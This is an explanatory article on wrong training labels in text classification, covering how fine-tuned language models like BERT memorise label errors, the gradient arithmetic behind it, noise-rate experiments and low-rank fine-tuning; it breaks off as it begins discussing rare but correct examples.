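# Wrong training labels in text classification: how neural networks memorise them, and how re-weighting examples can limit the damage

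## What annotation errors are and how a text classifier learns from labels

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of categories, or classes. For example, it might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or news stories into topics. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and they learn from examples labelled with a category. Some of those labels are wrong because the people or programs that supplied them made mistakes. A neural network that trains for long enough will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that the model predicts an example's recorded label only because that example was in the training set.

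One family of remedies, re-weighting, multiplies each example's contribution to training by a number, so that suspect examples influence the model less than trustworthy ones. But a correct label on an unusual text often looks as suspect as an error, so a scheme that reduces the influence of errors tends to reduce the influence of the unusual text too.

### From a pre-trained model to a classifier

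Developers usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned the patterns of a language from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task. Much of the research on wrong labels uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical set-up. The base version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters, converts each text into a list of 768 numbers. A small extra layer converts that list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

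At each training step, the program takes a batch of 32 labelled texts, measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch. Zhu and colleagues had 21,246 training examples from the IMDB film reviews, a standard dataset in which each review is labelled positive or negative, so an epoch took about 664 steps.

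Developers keep two further sets of examples out of training. They use the validation set (3,754 reviews in this case) during training, to choose settings and decide when to stop. They use the test set (25,000 reviews) at the end, to estimate how well the finished model does on new text. Wrong labels in the training set teach the model something false, those in the validation set can lead developers to choose a worse model, and those in the test set distort the final score. Zhu and colleagues kept their test labels clean but left errors in the validation set, reasoning that a project that cannot afford to check its training labels will seldom have a checked validation set either.

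### Three film reviews

Suppose a sentiment classifier's training set contains these three reviews, all with the recorded label "positive". The probabilities are invented, but a partly trained model might give similar ones.

| Review | Recorded label | Correct label | Model's probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: "This is an under-appreciated little gem of a movie." | positive | positive | 0.98 | 0.02 |
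| Mislabelled: "Lacks depth" | positive | negative | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| Rare: "Ruined every other thriller for me, and I may never forgive the director." | positive | positive | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The ordinary review comes from a set of annotation instructions, which use it as a clear example of praise. "Lacks depth" comes from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) reports that the treebank holds 11,855 one-sentence reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, and that at least three people labelled each sentence and each phrase within it. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) list "Lacks depth", labelled "positive", among the SST-2 texts they identify as mislabelled. The error may not come from SST-2 itself, because they flipped 10% of the labels on purpose in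 some of their experiments.

Errors of the same kind also occur naturally. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found an IMDB review that was labelled "negative" but ends "Definitely would recommend". Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) confirmed that it was positive.

The rare review is an invented example of praise phrased as complaint. A careful reader would call it positive at once, but most reviews containing "ruined" and "never forgive" are not positive. Real data also contains reviews with misleading wording. One SST-2 review, correctly labelled "negative", calls its film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found it among the negative reviews that their model had to memorise most.

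### Cross-entropy and the weighted loss

The last column of the table is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. Write z_k for the model's raw score for class k. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss of an example whose recorded label is y is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label:

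ℓ = −log p_y

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02. If the probability is 0.03, the loss is 3.51, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

What the model learns from an example depends on the gradient of this loss, meaning how fast the loss changes when each score changes. Substituting the first formula into the second gives ℓ = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum, which is p_k again. The first term contributes −1 for the recorded class and nothing for the others. So

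∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − r_k

where r_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the recorded label.

Training moves the scores against the gradient. For the ordinary review, the gradient on the "positive" score is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so training raises that score only slightly. For "Lacks depth" the gradient is 0.03 − 1 = −0.97, which gives a push nearly fifty times as strong, and in the wrong direction because the recorded label is false. The push stays strong until the model gives "positive" a high probability for those two words. The rare review gets a push of almost the same size (−0.95), but in the right direction, because its label is correct. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it contains only the model's probabilities and the recorded label, not the correct label.

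Ordinary training adds up the losses of all examples and treats them alike. Re-weighting gives example i a weight w_i and minimises

L = Σ_i w_i ℓ_i

The weight also multiplies the gradient, which becomes w_i (p_k − r_k). With a weight of 0.1, the gradient on the "positive" score for "Lacks depth" has a magnitude of 0.097 instead of 0.97. A weight of 0 removes an example from training, and a weight of 2 has the same effect on the total loss as including the example twice. If someone knew which labels were wrong, they could give those examples a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. Re-weighting schemes have to guess which labels are wrong, and a scheme that gave a weight of 0.1 to every example with a loss above 2 would reduce the influence of the rare review as well as the mislabelled one.

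### Errors, disagreements and ambiguous texts

A wrong label, or annotation error, is a training label that differs from the one a careful annotator would give under the task's guidelines. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) reproduces instructions for labelling SST-2 sentences as positive, negative or without sentiment. One sample sentence describes an actor as "one of the most exciting martial artists on the big screen" and gives no verdict on the film. Under the instructions, this sentence is positive because it praises an aspect of the film, so an annotator who marks it "no sentiment" has made an error. The same label would have been correct if the instructions had asked only for a verdict on the film as a whole.

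Careful annotators can legitimately disagree about the same text under the same guidelines, which is different from making an error. In natural language inference, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, Zheng and Jiang list a training pair in which the first sentence has a man "playing a keyboard" and the second has him "playing the piano". The recorded label is that the second follows from the first, but this depends on whether an electric keyboard counts as a piano, and sensible people disagree about that. *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets* (Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier work to separate such differences of opinion from slips of attention. Unlike a difference of opinion, a slip usually disappears when the same person looks again.

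Some texts are too ambiguous for any annotator to settle. SST-2 includes phrases cut out of longer sentences, and one of them, "of how horrible we are to ourselves and each other", was among the items that Talukdar and colleagues found their error filter had removed. The phrase could describe the theme of a good film or the effect of a bad one. A two-class scheme still requires the annotator to choose, and calling either label right or wrong would be arbitrary. A scheme with more labels can handle some of these cases. The instructions for *DynaSent* (2020), a sentiment dataset, allow a label for mixed sentiment with no clear overall direction, but an extra label doesn't help with a fragment that has no context.

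### The transition matrix and the types of error

The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. Researchers use a transition matrix to show which classes get confused with which, since the noise rate does not. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label. The entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label.

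Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used such a matrix to plant errors in four-class sentiment data. Each class keeps its correct label with probability 0.8, one other class, picked at random, receives 0.1, and the remaining two receive 0.05 each. Here is one matrix that fits the recipe:

| True class | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | Recorded neutral | Recorded mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
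| Positive | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Of 1,000 truly positive reviews, about 800 end up with the label "positive", 100 with "neutral" and 50 with each of the other two labels. The matrix gives every class the same 20% noise rate, so the overall rate is 20% whatever the mix of classes, but small classes end up with a larger share of errors among their recorded labels. In a dataset made up of 9,000 positive reviews and 1,000 mixed ones, about 450 positive reviews receive the label "mixed", while about 800 mixed reviews correctly receive it, so 36% of the reviews recorded as mixed are errors.

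Zhu and colleagues define the two simple matrices that most experiments use. Under uniform errors with noise rate ε and K classes, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets each of the other labels with probability ε/(K − 1). With four classes and a noise rate of 40%, those probabilities are 60% for the correct label and 13.3% for each wrong one. Under single-flip errors, the whole 40% goes to one wrong class. For example, every mislabelled sports story would be labelled business. With two classes, the two schemes are the same.

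The difference between uniform and single-flip errors matters at high noise rates. Experimenters usually want the correct label to remain the most probable one for each class, since otherwise the classifier would tend to learn a wrong label. With four classes, the correct label stays the most probable at noise rates below 75% for uniform errors, but only below 50% for single-flip errors. This is why Zhu and colleagues could test uniform errors at 70% but went no higher than 45% with single flips.

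In both schemes, and in any other that a transition matrix fully describes, errors are random, meaning that their probability depends at most on the true class and not on the wording of the text. Systematic errors depend on the text. For example, reviews that contain a certain word may get the wrong label far more often than others. One can still compute a transition matrix for such data by averaging over all the texts of a class, but the average hides this pattern. A classifier can learn the pattern, so systematic errors tend to do more damage than random ones at the same noise rate.

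### Where wrong labels come from

Careless annotators make nearly random errors. Zhu and colleagues note that some crowd workers answer at random or favour an option early in the list, and Chong and colleagues caught workers who spent implausibly little time on each review. But human mistakes also depend on the text. *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, a web page on the work of Chong and colleagues, describes a task in which annotators marked the part of speech of each word in a tweet, and two of them mistook the noun "advice" for the verb "advise". A uniform matrix cannot account for that mistake, because it is specific to one word. For these tweets, crowd workers' labels matched the experts' 80% of the time.

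Keyword rules are cheaper than human annotators, but their errors are systematic because a rule makes the same mistake whenever its keyword appears in a story on another topic. Zhu and colleagues studied news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two widely spoken African languages with little labelled data. A rule assigned the topic "Africa" to headlines using a list of African countries and their capitals. Compared with human labels, the rules were wrong on 33% of the Yorùbá training headlines and 50% of the Hausa ones. The Hausa rules often labelled political news as "Nigeria".

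Language models have become a common substitute for both, and they make their own kinds of errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined how Haiku and Sonnet, two of Anthropic's models, label online comments for toxicity. Among comments that humans had labelled harmless, the models flagged those containing "you" as toxic more often than the rest. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to associate the pronoun with toxicity as readily as it learns correct associations.

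Machine-generated labels can also contain many errors when nobody checks them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) re-examined a test of medical calculations whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. An automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors, including one where GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. This rate does not carry over to text classification, which is a different task.

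### How common wrong labels are

The best-known count of label errors is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which audited the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks (six of images, three of text and one of audio). An algorithm compared a model's predictions with the recorded labels and flagged the most likely errors. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported its recorded label, and about half of the flagged items met this criterion. Averaged over the ten sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. This figure is a minimum because nobody checked the items the algorithm had not flagged. Among the text sets, the rate was 1.1% for the 20 Newsgroups postings, 2.9% for IMDB and 3.9% for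 Amazon product reviews.

Errors are hard to separate from disagreements in practice, as the IMDB figure shows. Most workers agreed on a different label for only 173 of the 725 errors, and no label had a majority for the other 552. Chong and colleagues suspected that poor work explained part of this, so they repeated the check with stricter requirements for the workers. Agreement rose sharply, and the total fell to 541 errors, of which 183 had an agreed alternative. So between 2% and 3% of the IMDB test labels lack majority support, but a majority agreed on a different label for only about 0.7%.

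Recent audits of other datasets find similarly low error rates, which also depend on who does the checking. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compared 301,353 word labels in CoNLL-2003 with a corrected version and found 1.2% of them wrong. CoNLL-2003 is a set of news articles in which annotators marked names of people, places and organisations, and the count includes words that aren't part of any name, which lowers the rate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. One language model acting as judge confirmed 191 errors. The count fell to 118 when two of three judges had to agree, and to 38 when all three did.

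Land (2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspect items in benchmarks for language models. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Land traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single defensible answer.

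All these figures should be revised upwards, because an audit that relies on a model to flag errors works only if the model has learned mostly from correct labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents whose creators never specified the boundaries between categories. The resulting errors are frequent and follow the same pattern in the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on such data learns the mistaken convention and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels, so an automated audit passes them as correct. Only human review could establish the error rate. Low error rates from automated audits are therefore more believable when errors are scattered than when labels came from a rule or another model.

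## How a classifier comes to memorise wrong labels

Cross-entropy loss pushes a model to predict every recorded label, right or wrong. Early in training, however, a network usually predicts the correct class for a mislabelled example, and only later switches to the recorded one. Early stopping and most re-weighting schemes depend on this delay, so its cause and length matter.

### Memorising, fitting and reciting

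Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave an exact definition of memorising a label. Take a training algorithm A, a dataset S, and one example i in it, with text x_i and recorded label y_i. Write h for the model that training produces. Then

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i after training on S] − P[h(x_i) = y_i after training on S without example i]

The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance. Programs usually shuffle the examples and start the final layer from random values, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. One can estimate the measure directly by training many models with the example and many without it, then comparing how often each group predicts the recorded label. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. The probabilities below are invented to show how the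 measure treats different cases.

| Example | Recorded label | Correct label | Trained with it | Trained without it | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an under-appreciated little gem of a movie." | positive | positive | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| "Lacks depth" | positive | negative | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| "Ruined every other thriller for me..." | positive | positive | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
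| Political headline labelled by a keyword rule | Nigeria | politics | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The model memorises both "Lacks depth", whose label is wrong, and the rare review, whose label is right. A high value therefore shows that the model would not have learned the label from the rest of the data, but not whether the label is correct. (Feldman argues that memorising can even improve accuracy on rare kinds of text.) The headline has a wrong label but a value near zero, because hundreds of other headlines carry the same mistake and the model would have made it even without this example. A model can reproduce systematic errors without memorising any one of them, so a technique that only prevents memorisation will leave those errors in place.

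Fitting an example means only that the trained model predicts its recorded label, which is a weaker condition than memorising it. The model fits all four examples in the table. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise the many papers that use "memorisation" as a synonym for "fitting" or "learning". They cite a definition for language models that counts a passage as memorised whenever the model predicts its next word correctly, and point out that this is simply accuracy.

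Memorisation can also mean verbatim recall. In one definition that Wei and colleagues collect, a language model has memorised a string if the string appears in at most k training documents and the model produces it when prompted with the words that came before it. That definition suits questions of privacy, such as whether a model will reveal someone's phone number. A classifier outputs only a category, so it can memorise a review's label without being able to reproduce the review's text.

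Feldman also shows that the mean memorisation value over the training set equals, on average, the gap between training and test accuracy. For a classifier that scores 99% on its training set and 85% on new texts, the mean is about 0.14.

Training two sets of models for every example takes too much computation for most purposes, so researchers usually change some labels deliberately and record how often the model predicts the false label at each stage of training. This works well for random errors, because a model trained without the mislabelled example would seldom predict its false label. With systematic errors, the model may have learned the false label from other examples, so the method measures fitting rather than memorisation.

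### Why the correct labels win at first

A 2017 paper by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made memorisation a central puzzle in the field. As Feldman recounts, their image classifiers reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after the researchers replaced all the labels with random ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised them one by one. Also in 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. The gradient of cross-entropy, which is the predicted probability minus the recorded label, explains both findings.

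Suppose a training set contains 1,000 positive reviews, 200 of which are wrongly labelled negative. Suppose also, to begin with, that the model uses only features the reviews share, such as words of praise, so it gives them all the same probability p of being positive. Each of the 800 correct labels then pushes the "positive" score up with strength 1 − p, and each of the 200 wrong labels pushes it down with strength p.

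| Probability of "positive" (p) | Push from each correct label | Push from each wrong label | Net push towards "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

At the start, every example has an equally strong effect on p, the predicted probability of "positive", and p rises because correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one. As p rises, the correctly labelled examples have less effect because the prediction is closer to their label, and the wrongly labelled ones have more. The two effects balance at p = 0.8, the share of correct labels. The model now predicts "positive" for all 1,000 reviews, including the 200 recorded as "negative".

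Training continues beyond this point because each review also has wording of its own. A feature that occurs in only one review gets its gradient from that review alone, so no other review can cancel it. At p = 0.8, a mislabelled review produces a gradient on its own features four times as large as a correctly labelled one does. Measured by squared size, the 200 mislabelled reviews now contribute 80% of the gradient on these individual features (200 × 0.8² = 128, against 800 × 0.2² = 32), up from 20% at the start. Further training therefore mostly teaches the model to associate the unique wording of the mislabelled reviews with their wrong labels, until it predicts "negative" for each of them.

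Memorising a wrong label does harm because the peculiarities of the mislabelled text can also occur in other texts. If a new review shares the phrase "lacks depth" with a mislabelled one, the model is more likely to misjudge it. Feldman's theory similarly assumes that a model's prediction on one example is correlated with its predictions on others of the same kind. The more wrong labels a model has memorised, the more new texts will resemble a mislabelled example.

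### A proof for linear classifiers

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that the same sequence occurs in a much simpler model than a neural network. Their data are high-dimensional points in two clusters, centred on v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. A point's true class is its cluster. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces the label, so on average a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong. The model is a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. It starts from a random position and learns by gradient descent on cross-entropy, taking small steps that each reduce the loss.

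The gradient is a sum of the data points, each multiplied by its predicted probability minus its recorded label. The proof tracks how this multiplier changes during training.

1. In a space of many dimensions a random starting direction is almost exactly perpendicular to v, so the first predictions carry no information about the true classes. The multipliers all have a similar size, and the gradient is close to a plain average of the points, with a sign that depends on the recorded label. A correctly labelled point contributes on average +1 in the direction of v and a wrongly labelled one −1. With 20% wrong labels the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier turns towards v. If the clusters are tight enough, its accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true classes, rises from about 50% to over 99.99%.

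2. During the same period the average squared multiplier of the correct examples shrinks, while that of the wrong examples grows.

3. Once the classifier has turned towards v, the gradient points increasingly in other directions. Liu and colleagues assume almost as many dimensions as training points (with 20% wrong labels, more than 8,000 dimensions for 10,000 points). In that case a flat boundary that agrees with every recorded label, including the wrong ones, almost certainly exists. They show this by counting. The labellings that no flat boundary can produce are so few that a set with this many random errors has a vanishing chance of being one of them. Gradient descent on cross-entropy is known to reach a perfect separation whenever one exists, so the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

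The argument does not depend on layers or any other property of neural networks. Liu and colleagues note that in a neural network too, a label enters the gradient only through the difference between the prediction and the recorded label. When they trained an image network on photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random, it first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs and later memorised the wrong labels. They then designed an extra loss term that keeps the model close to its early predictions.

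The proof covers only random errors. If a keyword rule had produced the wrong labels, the mislabelled examples would share a direction of their own (the keyword), and the classifier could learn that direction early, along with the correct pattern. The theorem also describes the limit of very large datasets, so a developer cannot use it to predict how many epochs will pass before memorisation begins.

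### Correct answers underneath memorised ones

A neural network can keep the pattern it learned early even after it has memorised the errors. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind BERT and current language models) from scratch to add four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a wrong answer in which every digit was false, so that no partial calculation could produce it. By step 4,000 the model gave the true answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the false answers. By the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly and still added unseen numbers correctly.

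Du and colleagues then looked at the model's intermediate layers. Applying the final output step to the third of the four layers gave the true first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the false one for about 10%. At the last layer, those shares were about 0% and 100%. The model apparently still did the addition, then overrode the result at the end. In a second task, which required combining two facts about people's relationships, erasing the intermediate result from the model's internal state made it worse at recalling the memorised wrong answers, so memorisation relied partly on the reasoning that those answers contradicted.

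These tasks have an exact rule, unlike sentiment and topic classification, and 5% is a low noise rate. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse as the rate rises. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) suggests that models may retain the rule after their accuracy falls. In arithmetic tasks with about 80% wrong labels, models still learned the rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it.

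Sometimes a small network memorises its training set first and learns the general rule much later, a phenomenon called grokking. Du and colleagues cite it as a reason not to claim that generalisation always comes first.

### Three phases in BERT

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed the process in BERT. Their main task was to find the names in the CoNLL-2003 news articles, which requires a label for every word. They randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the training labels and measured performance throughout fine-tuning. Training fell into three phases:

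- **Fitting.** Scores on the training and validation sets rise quickly as the model learns the common patterns.
- **Settling.** Both scores stay nearly flat for several epochs. The model ignores the wrong labels and predicts the correct ones instead. The more wrong labels there are, the shorter this phase is.
- **Memorisation.** The training score rises again as the model learns the wrong labels, and the validation score falls.

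With 30% of the labels wrong, the validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. Tänzer and colleagues found almost no training examples whose recorded label the model predicted for the first time in its third or fourth epoch. One interpretation, which they did not test, is that the shared push in the worked example above has died away and the individual pushes have not yet accumulated.

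During this phase, the model's predictions differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples have high losses. Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into two groups by loss after four epochs and treated the high-loss group as mislabelled. They measured the result by F1, which is high only if most of the flagged examples are mislabelled and few mislabelled examples are missed. F1 was above 90% at every noise rate, and their detailed results range from 94% at 10% noise to 98% at 50%.

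Pre-training seems to cause most of this. A network with BERT's architecture but random starting values scored lower overall and had no settling phase, as its accuracy on the wrong labels rose steadily from the beginning. It also forgot more of what it learned. The pre-trained model later misclassified, at least once, 3% of the examples it had classified correctly, compared with 10% for the model without pre-training and 78% for an older type of network that reads text word by word. Pre-training does not guarantee the same effect with other kinds of data. An image network pre-trained on ImageNet began to memorise wrong labels at once when Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned it on another set of pictures.

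A plausible reason is that a pre-trained language model already represents texts of similar meaning in similar ways. It needs only small changes to learn a rule that covers most examples, but larger ones to treat a single text differently from similar texts. The same property has a drawback, as BERT also ignored correctly labelled classes with too few examples.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, went through the same three phases, and RoBERTa was the slowest to memorise the wrong labels. All these results are for random errors, so the long settling phase may not occur when a keyword rule or a language model assigned the labels.

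### Noise sweeps on language models in 2026

Two studies raised the noise rate step by step on newer models. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned three openly available language models released between 2019 and 2024: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). They trained on 10,000 Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative and tested on 1,000 reviews with clean labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question and picks one of several named answers, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. A language model had written all 2,818 training examples and all 1,065 test items.

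| Model and type of error | Clean labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Li and Sen) | 91.3 | – | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (Li and Sen) | 94.4 | – | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (Li and Sen) | 94.1 | – | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Laya, uniform errors (Khan and Misri) | 86.9 | 86.7 | 83.5 | – | 78.1 |
| Laya, single-flip errors between confusable answers (Khan and Misri) | 86.9 | – | 79.4 | – | – |

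The figures are test accuracy in per cent. GPT-2 and Qwen2 lost little accuracy when 20% of the training labels were wrong, but a great deal at 40%. In a two-class task with 40% wrong labels, the correct label has only a narrow majority. Typing errors had almost no effect by comparison. GPT-2 still scored 90.9% when Li and Sen introduced them into 40% of the training texts and left the labels alone.

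In the Llama-2 row, the model did better with 30% wrong labels than with clean ones, which is very unlikely to be a real effect. In a separate question-answering task, its score was 85.7 with clean data, 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, so 30% did the most damage. Li and Sen obtained the GPT-2 figure of 75.5% by flipping the labels of examples selected for their influence on the model. When they flipped 40% at random, accuracy was 82.3%.

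Uniform errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference to Laya (a loss of 0.2 points), but errors in 20% lowered its score by 3.4 points and errors in 40% by 8.7. When the errors always went to one confusable answer, a 20% rate lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from uniform errors. For the confusable answer, Khan and Misri chose the wrong option to which models trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. For instance, login questions were relabelled as password questions.

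One possible reason such errors are worse is that they can make the wrong label more likely than the right one. Take a borderline message that is 55% likely to be about logging in and 45% likely to be about passwords. Uniform errors shrink this difference but never reverse it. But if 20% of login labels change to "password" and 20% of password labels change to some third topic, the recorded label is "login" with probability 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and "password" with probability 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.47. A model that fits the recorded labels perfectly will then choose the wrong answer. It can do so without memorising anything, because many examples share the same pattern of errors. Khan and Misri did not test this explanation. They also point out that they never tested errors that all went to one unrelated answer, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of errors going to a confusable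 answer from the effect of errors going to a single answer.

Real errors may lie between the two schemes. A model from another developer disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On multiple-choice questions, it chose the confusable answer in 16 of 33 disagreements (48%), compared with about 27% expected by chance.

Wrong labels also did more damage when there was less data. With half the training set, 20% uniform errors caused a drop of 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the full set. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% uniform errors was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples, or 39% of its size.

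Khan and Misri did not measure how well Laya fitted its training set, so whether it memorised any of the wrong labels is unknown. Its confidence is weak, indirect evidence that it did not. A model trained on clean labels was on average 6.6 points more confident than it was accurate, while one trained with 40% uniform errors was 24.3 points less confident than it was accurate. Such low confidence is roughly what the worked example predicts for a model that has learned only the shared pattern, because its probabilities settle near the share of correct labels. A model that had memorised the errors would be confident about nearly everything in its training set. But Khan and Misri adjusted the model's confidence using a slice of the same corrupted data, which could also have lowered it.

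### What a single training run can show

Each Llama-2 figure in the table and every noisy Laya result comes from one run. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices. A different seed gives a different model, but a single run doesn't show how much the model would change.

With clean labels and the full training set, Laya scored between 86.8% and 86.9% on all four seeds, although two such models still gave different answers to 9.5% of the test items. A loss of 3.4 points looks large next to so small a spread. But this comparison assumes that noisy runs vary as little as clean ones, and Li and Sen's results give reason to doubt that. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on the Yelp reviews with three more seeds. With clean labels, the accuracies were between 94.0% and 94.5%. With 40% wrong labels and otherwise identical conditions, the three seeds gave 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, the last of which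 is far worse than guessing.

The statistical tests in these papers do not measure how much results vary between training runs. Khan and Misri give a 95% interval for the effect of 10% uniform errors, from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. They computed it by comparing two finished models on the same test items, so it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

A single run can show that something is possible, such as Llama-2 collapsing at 40% noise. Agreement between single runs of different models is also useful evidence, and GPT-2, Qwen2 and Laya all got much worse between 20% and 40%. Laya's large gap between single-flip and uniform errors is probably real too, since it agrees with older work and with the calculation above. But these results aren't enough to show that 10% is a safe noise rate, or that Llama-2 tolerates errors better than Qwen2.

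### Does low-rank fine-tuning memorise less?

Many developers no longer adjust all of a model's parameters. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze the pre-trained weights and train a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. A weight matrix of 768 by 768 contains 589,824 numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has only 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288. With so few adjustable numbers, the model should be less able to store individual exceptions.

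Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, turned this intuition into a theorem. For a d-by-k weight matrix, a correction of rank r has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, which is 12,224 in the example. With more training examples than this, there are some ways of labelling them that no correction of that rank can reproduce. The errors in a particular dataset may not be among these, however, and real systems adapt many matrices at once, which raises the limit. In Steele's experiments on news topics, corrections of rank 2 and 4 failed to fit all the wrong labels after 50 epochs, but those of rank 32 and 64 came close to 100% training accuracy even with 40% of the labels wrong. Higher ranks also began to memorise sooner. Steele did not run full fine-tuning for comparison.

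*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compared the two, using BERT on five-class film reviews (SST-5) and on bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types (BANKING77). The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, then the average over the last few epochs, all with uniform label errors.

| Dataset and noise rate | Full fine-tuning: best / late | LoRA: best / late |
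|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% | 51.3 / 47.0 | 52.0 / 49.5 |
| SST-5, 40% | 50.6 / 42.9 | 50.2 / 47.5 |
| SST-5, 60% | 47.9 / 35.5 | 48.2 / 46.1 |
| BANKING77, 40% | 84.3 / 72.6 | 86.8 / 85.8 |
| BANKING77, 60% | 78.2 / 58.5 | 81.9 / 77.5 |

LoRA's main benefit is that accuracy falls much less late in training. On SST-5 the best scores are almost the same with or without LoRA, so a developer who knew when to stop would gain little from it. On BANKING77 LoRA also has a higher peak. Its limited capacity affects correct labels as well. Kim and colleagues found that LoRA and similar methods fitted correctly labelled examples much less closely when the training data also contained wrong labels than when all of it was clean.

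Li and Sen found no benefit from LoRA: with 40% wrong labels, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. They trained it for only three epochs, which may have been too few to show the late decline that Kim and colleagues observed. The Llama-2 run that collapsed to 27.2% also used low-rank fine-tuning, so a low rank does not prevent every failure at high noise rates.

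## Rare but correct examples, and why they look like errors

A mislabelled example has a high loss until the model memorises its wrong label, so a developer can look for errors by sorting the training set by loss. Correctly labelled examples can also have high losses, because they are of a kind that is rare in the training set, are difficult to learn, or have no clear right answer.

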